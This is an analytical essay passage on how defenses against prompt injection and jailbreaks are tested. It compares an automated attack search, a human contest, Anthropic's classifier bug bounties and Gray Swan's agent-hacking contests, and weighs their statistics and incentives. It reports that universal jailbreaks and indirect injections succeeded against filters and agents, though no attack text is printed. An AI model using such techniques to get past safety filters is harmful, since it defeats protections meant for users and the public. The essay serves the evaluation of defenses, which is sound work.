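In the GPT-5 Mini columns, a zero for the ready-made attack is little evidence that a defense works. The attack never worked on this model, even with no defense, so a developer could add any filter and report a perfect score.

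The same columns show less uniform results than the paper's summary, which gives success rates above 90% for most defenses. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The team expected a larger search to overcome this but did not run one. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

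The team chose defenses to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from its results what share of all published defenses would fail. It also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside material, because its attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks. One of those designs is CaMeL, which five of the fourteen authors had helped create. Their technical reason is sound, and they describe a fair way to test such designs, using tasks in which the plan depends on the outside material. That test would be more convincing if the people running it had not designed one of the defenses.

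### People against automated search

The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place, and the shortest successful text in each challenge earned $200. With 40 challenges, at most 47 people could have won money, so more than 450 received none.

Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They beat every challenge. The organizers had set the same task with and without each defense, and in some cases attacks succeeded more often when the defense was present. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and how much they had already learned. A contest like this can prove that a defense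 fails, but its success rates are a poor measure of how much the defense helps.

For 29 combinations of task, model and defense, the team could compare the contestants with its automated search. At least one person succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. It is tempting to conclude that people are much better at this, but the search had one run at each combination and the contestants had up to several hundred. If 300 people each have only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

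$$
1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.
$$

Individual results were much closer. Three people attempted all 29, and the best succeeded in 75%, or about two more of the 29 than the search. The search did better than the other two people. Much of the crowd's advantage may therefore have come from its size, and the team acknowledged that the search would probably also improve if run repeatedly.

### Anthropic's bounties

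A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described one for filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, invited testers on Anthropic's behalf. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions.

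According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the same work, 183 people took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the total. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One seemed to, but the tester had benefited from a software error that let some text through after the filter flagged it.

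That was a good result for a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. This shows how quickly the first result could go out of date, but it does not prove that an open crowd is better than invited testers, because the two versions differed.

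Anthropic later raised the top reward to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported tests of that generation of filters and three newer systems. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the older filters, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. One of the newer systems replaced a filter that checked the model's answers alone with one that checked each question and answer together. Testers found one universal jailbreak in that system, after 100 hours.

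Cunningham and colleagues also compared the systems by how often testers found a serious flaw, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in enough detail. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older filters and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, which is roughly half the rate. Two is a very small number, however. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4.2 serious flaws. If flaws turn up at random, the chance of finding two or fewer is

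$$
e^{-4.2}\left(1+4.2+\frac{4.2^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.21.
$$

Even if the new filter had been no better, testers would have had about a one-in-five chance of doing this badly. When successes are this rare, even hundreds of thousands of queries can be weak evidence.

According to a footnote in the same paper, bounty testers made 569,000 queries to a cheaper two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and again found none. Since the experts had found jailbreaks that earlier testing missed, this result should not be read as proof that none exists.

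### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, runs contests that cover many developers' models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), its report with the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest held in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, which works out to about $2.80 in prize money per success. Every model failed at least once at every type of task.

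The government institute co-sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Software judged the entries first, and institute experts could rule on appeals, so the companies did not make the final decision on whether their own models had failed.

A second contest, in late 2025, focused on prompt injections that the user would not notice. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

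Anthropic had proposed the contest and its model came out best, which deserves some suspicion, but the organizers took sensible precautions. They hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and for most tasks a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. A sponsor would have found it hard to steer testers away from its own model.

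A few people again had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several tasks and models with only small changes. In each of four families, a single user supplied all the examples.

The contest is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bounty that Reflection, Beam's developer, is sponsoring with other AI companies.

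### What they test and what they publish

| Program | Testers | Money | What they attacked | What the organizers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* | Over 500 | $20,000 in prizes | Published defenses | Success rates by defense and model, some examples |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 active | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | Anthropic's prototype filters | Totals and a description of the filters |
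| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | $55,000 paid | Anthropic's demonstration version | Totals and winners' results |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | 22 models from eight companies, some unreleased | Totals, success rates, selected examples |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 in prizes | 13 models, including one published defense | Success rates, testing software, 95 attacks |

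Only the first of these set out to test published defenses. The others mostly measured how often a product failed, which is useful but isn't a break in the sense used for image defenses, because companies seldom claim that their models will resist every attack. The products in the late 2025 contest were also not quite the ones that customers use, because Gray Swan asked companies to turn off any extra filters.

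The only published defense in that contest was a version of SecAlign, the method behind MetaSecAlign. Meta had helped develop SecAlign and advised the organizers on how to run it. A university group without such a partner would have had nobody to put its defense forward.

The testers do not get their names on the papers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists only Anthropic employees as authors. The paper on the late 2025 contest has 31 authors, of whom 17 worked at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic and the rest at Gray Swan or at the British and American government institutes. *The Attacker Moves Second* lists the two organizers of its human contest as authors, but the team anonymized the contestants' data. A student who breaks a defense alone could post a preprint under her name, but if she breaks it in a contest, she may get a prize and still have no paper for other researchers to cite.

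Outsiders also have less to check than they did with image defenses, where anyone with the code could repeat a break. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total, and chose ones that had failed against every closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the two government institutes everything. Keeping the other attacks from the public is reasonable because a working attack on a product in daily use could harm its users, but other researchers must take most of the results on trust.

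### More hours, spent elsewhere

The gain in labor is large. Testing 60 published defenses at the earlier high estimate of 98 hours each would take 5,880 hours, and Anthropic's first bounty attracted about 4,720 hours for a single prototype. This comparison somewhat overstates the bounty's labor, because the 98 hours were experts' hours and many bounty testers were presumably less skilled. Still, both testers and money are available. The $171,800 from Gray Swan's spring contest, divided among the same 60 defenses, would fund a prize of almost $2,900 for each, far more than the $150 dinner that Carlini offered.

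Paying only for success, like volunteer checking, also discourages work on strong defenses. A tester who spends 40 hours on a strong defense and fails earns nothing, so she has good reason to move to an easier target. Contest organizers can partly correct this by giving each target its own prize, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did. Salaried testers face this problem less, and most of that paper's authors had salaries from AI companies.

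These salaried researchers still reported results that embarrassed an employer. A team with six Google DeepMind employees reported that its attack on Gemini with Model Armor, a Google product, succeeded 90% of the time. Anthropic likewise published the universal jailbreaks that testers had found in its own filters. Unlike an academic who publishes a defense, a company has a practical reason to look for flaws, since criminals may find them after release.

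A company that runs a bounty decides what to test and which results to release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks of the company's own deployed filters. That limit is reasonable for a company spending its own money, but it excludes every defense the company doesn't use. If another firm ran a bounty and didn't disclose a bad result, outsiders wouldn't know to ask about it. Carlini and his co-authors, by contrast, had no stake in most of the image defenses they broke and could publish whatever they found.

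Sponsors have the least reason to pay for tests of a defense that exists only in a conference paper. No customer depends on it, so nobody loses money if it fails, but other researchers may still cite it and build on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that defense authors spend some time attacking their own work by hand and release it in a form that others can easily query. That would make outside tests easier, but testers would still need a reason to run them.
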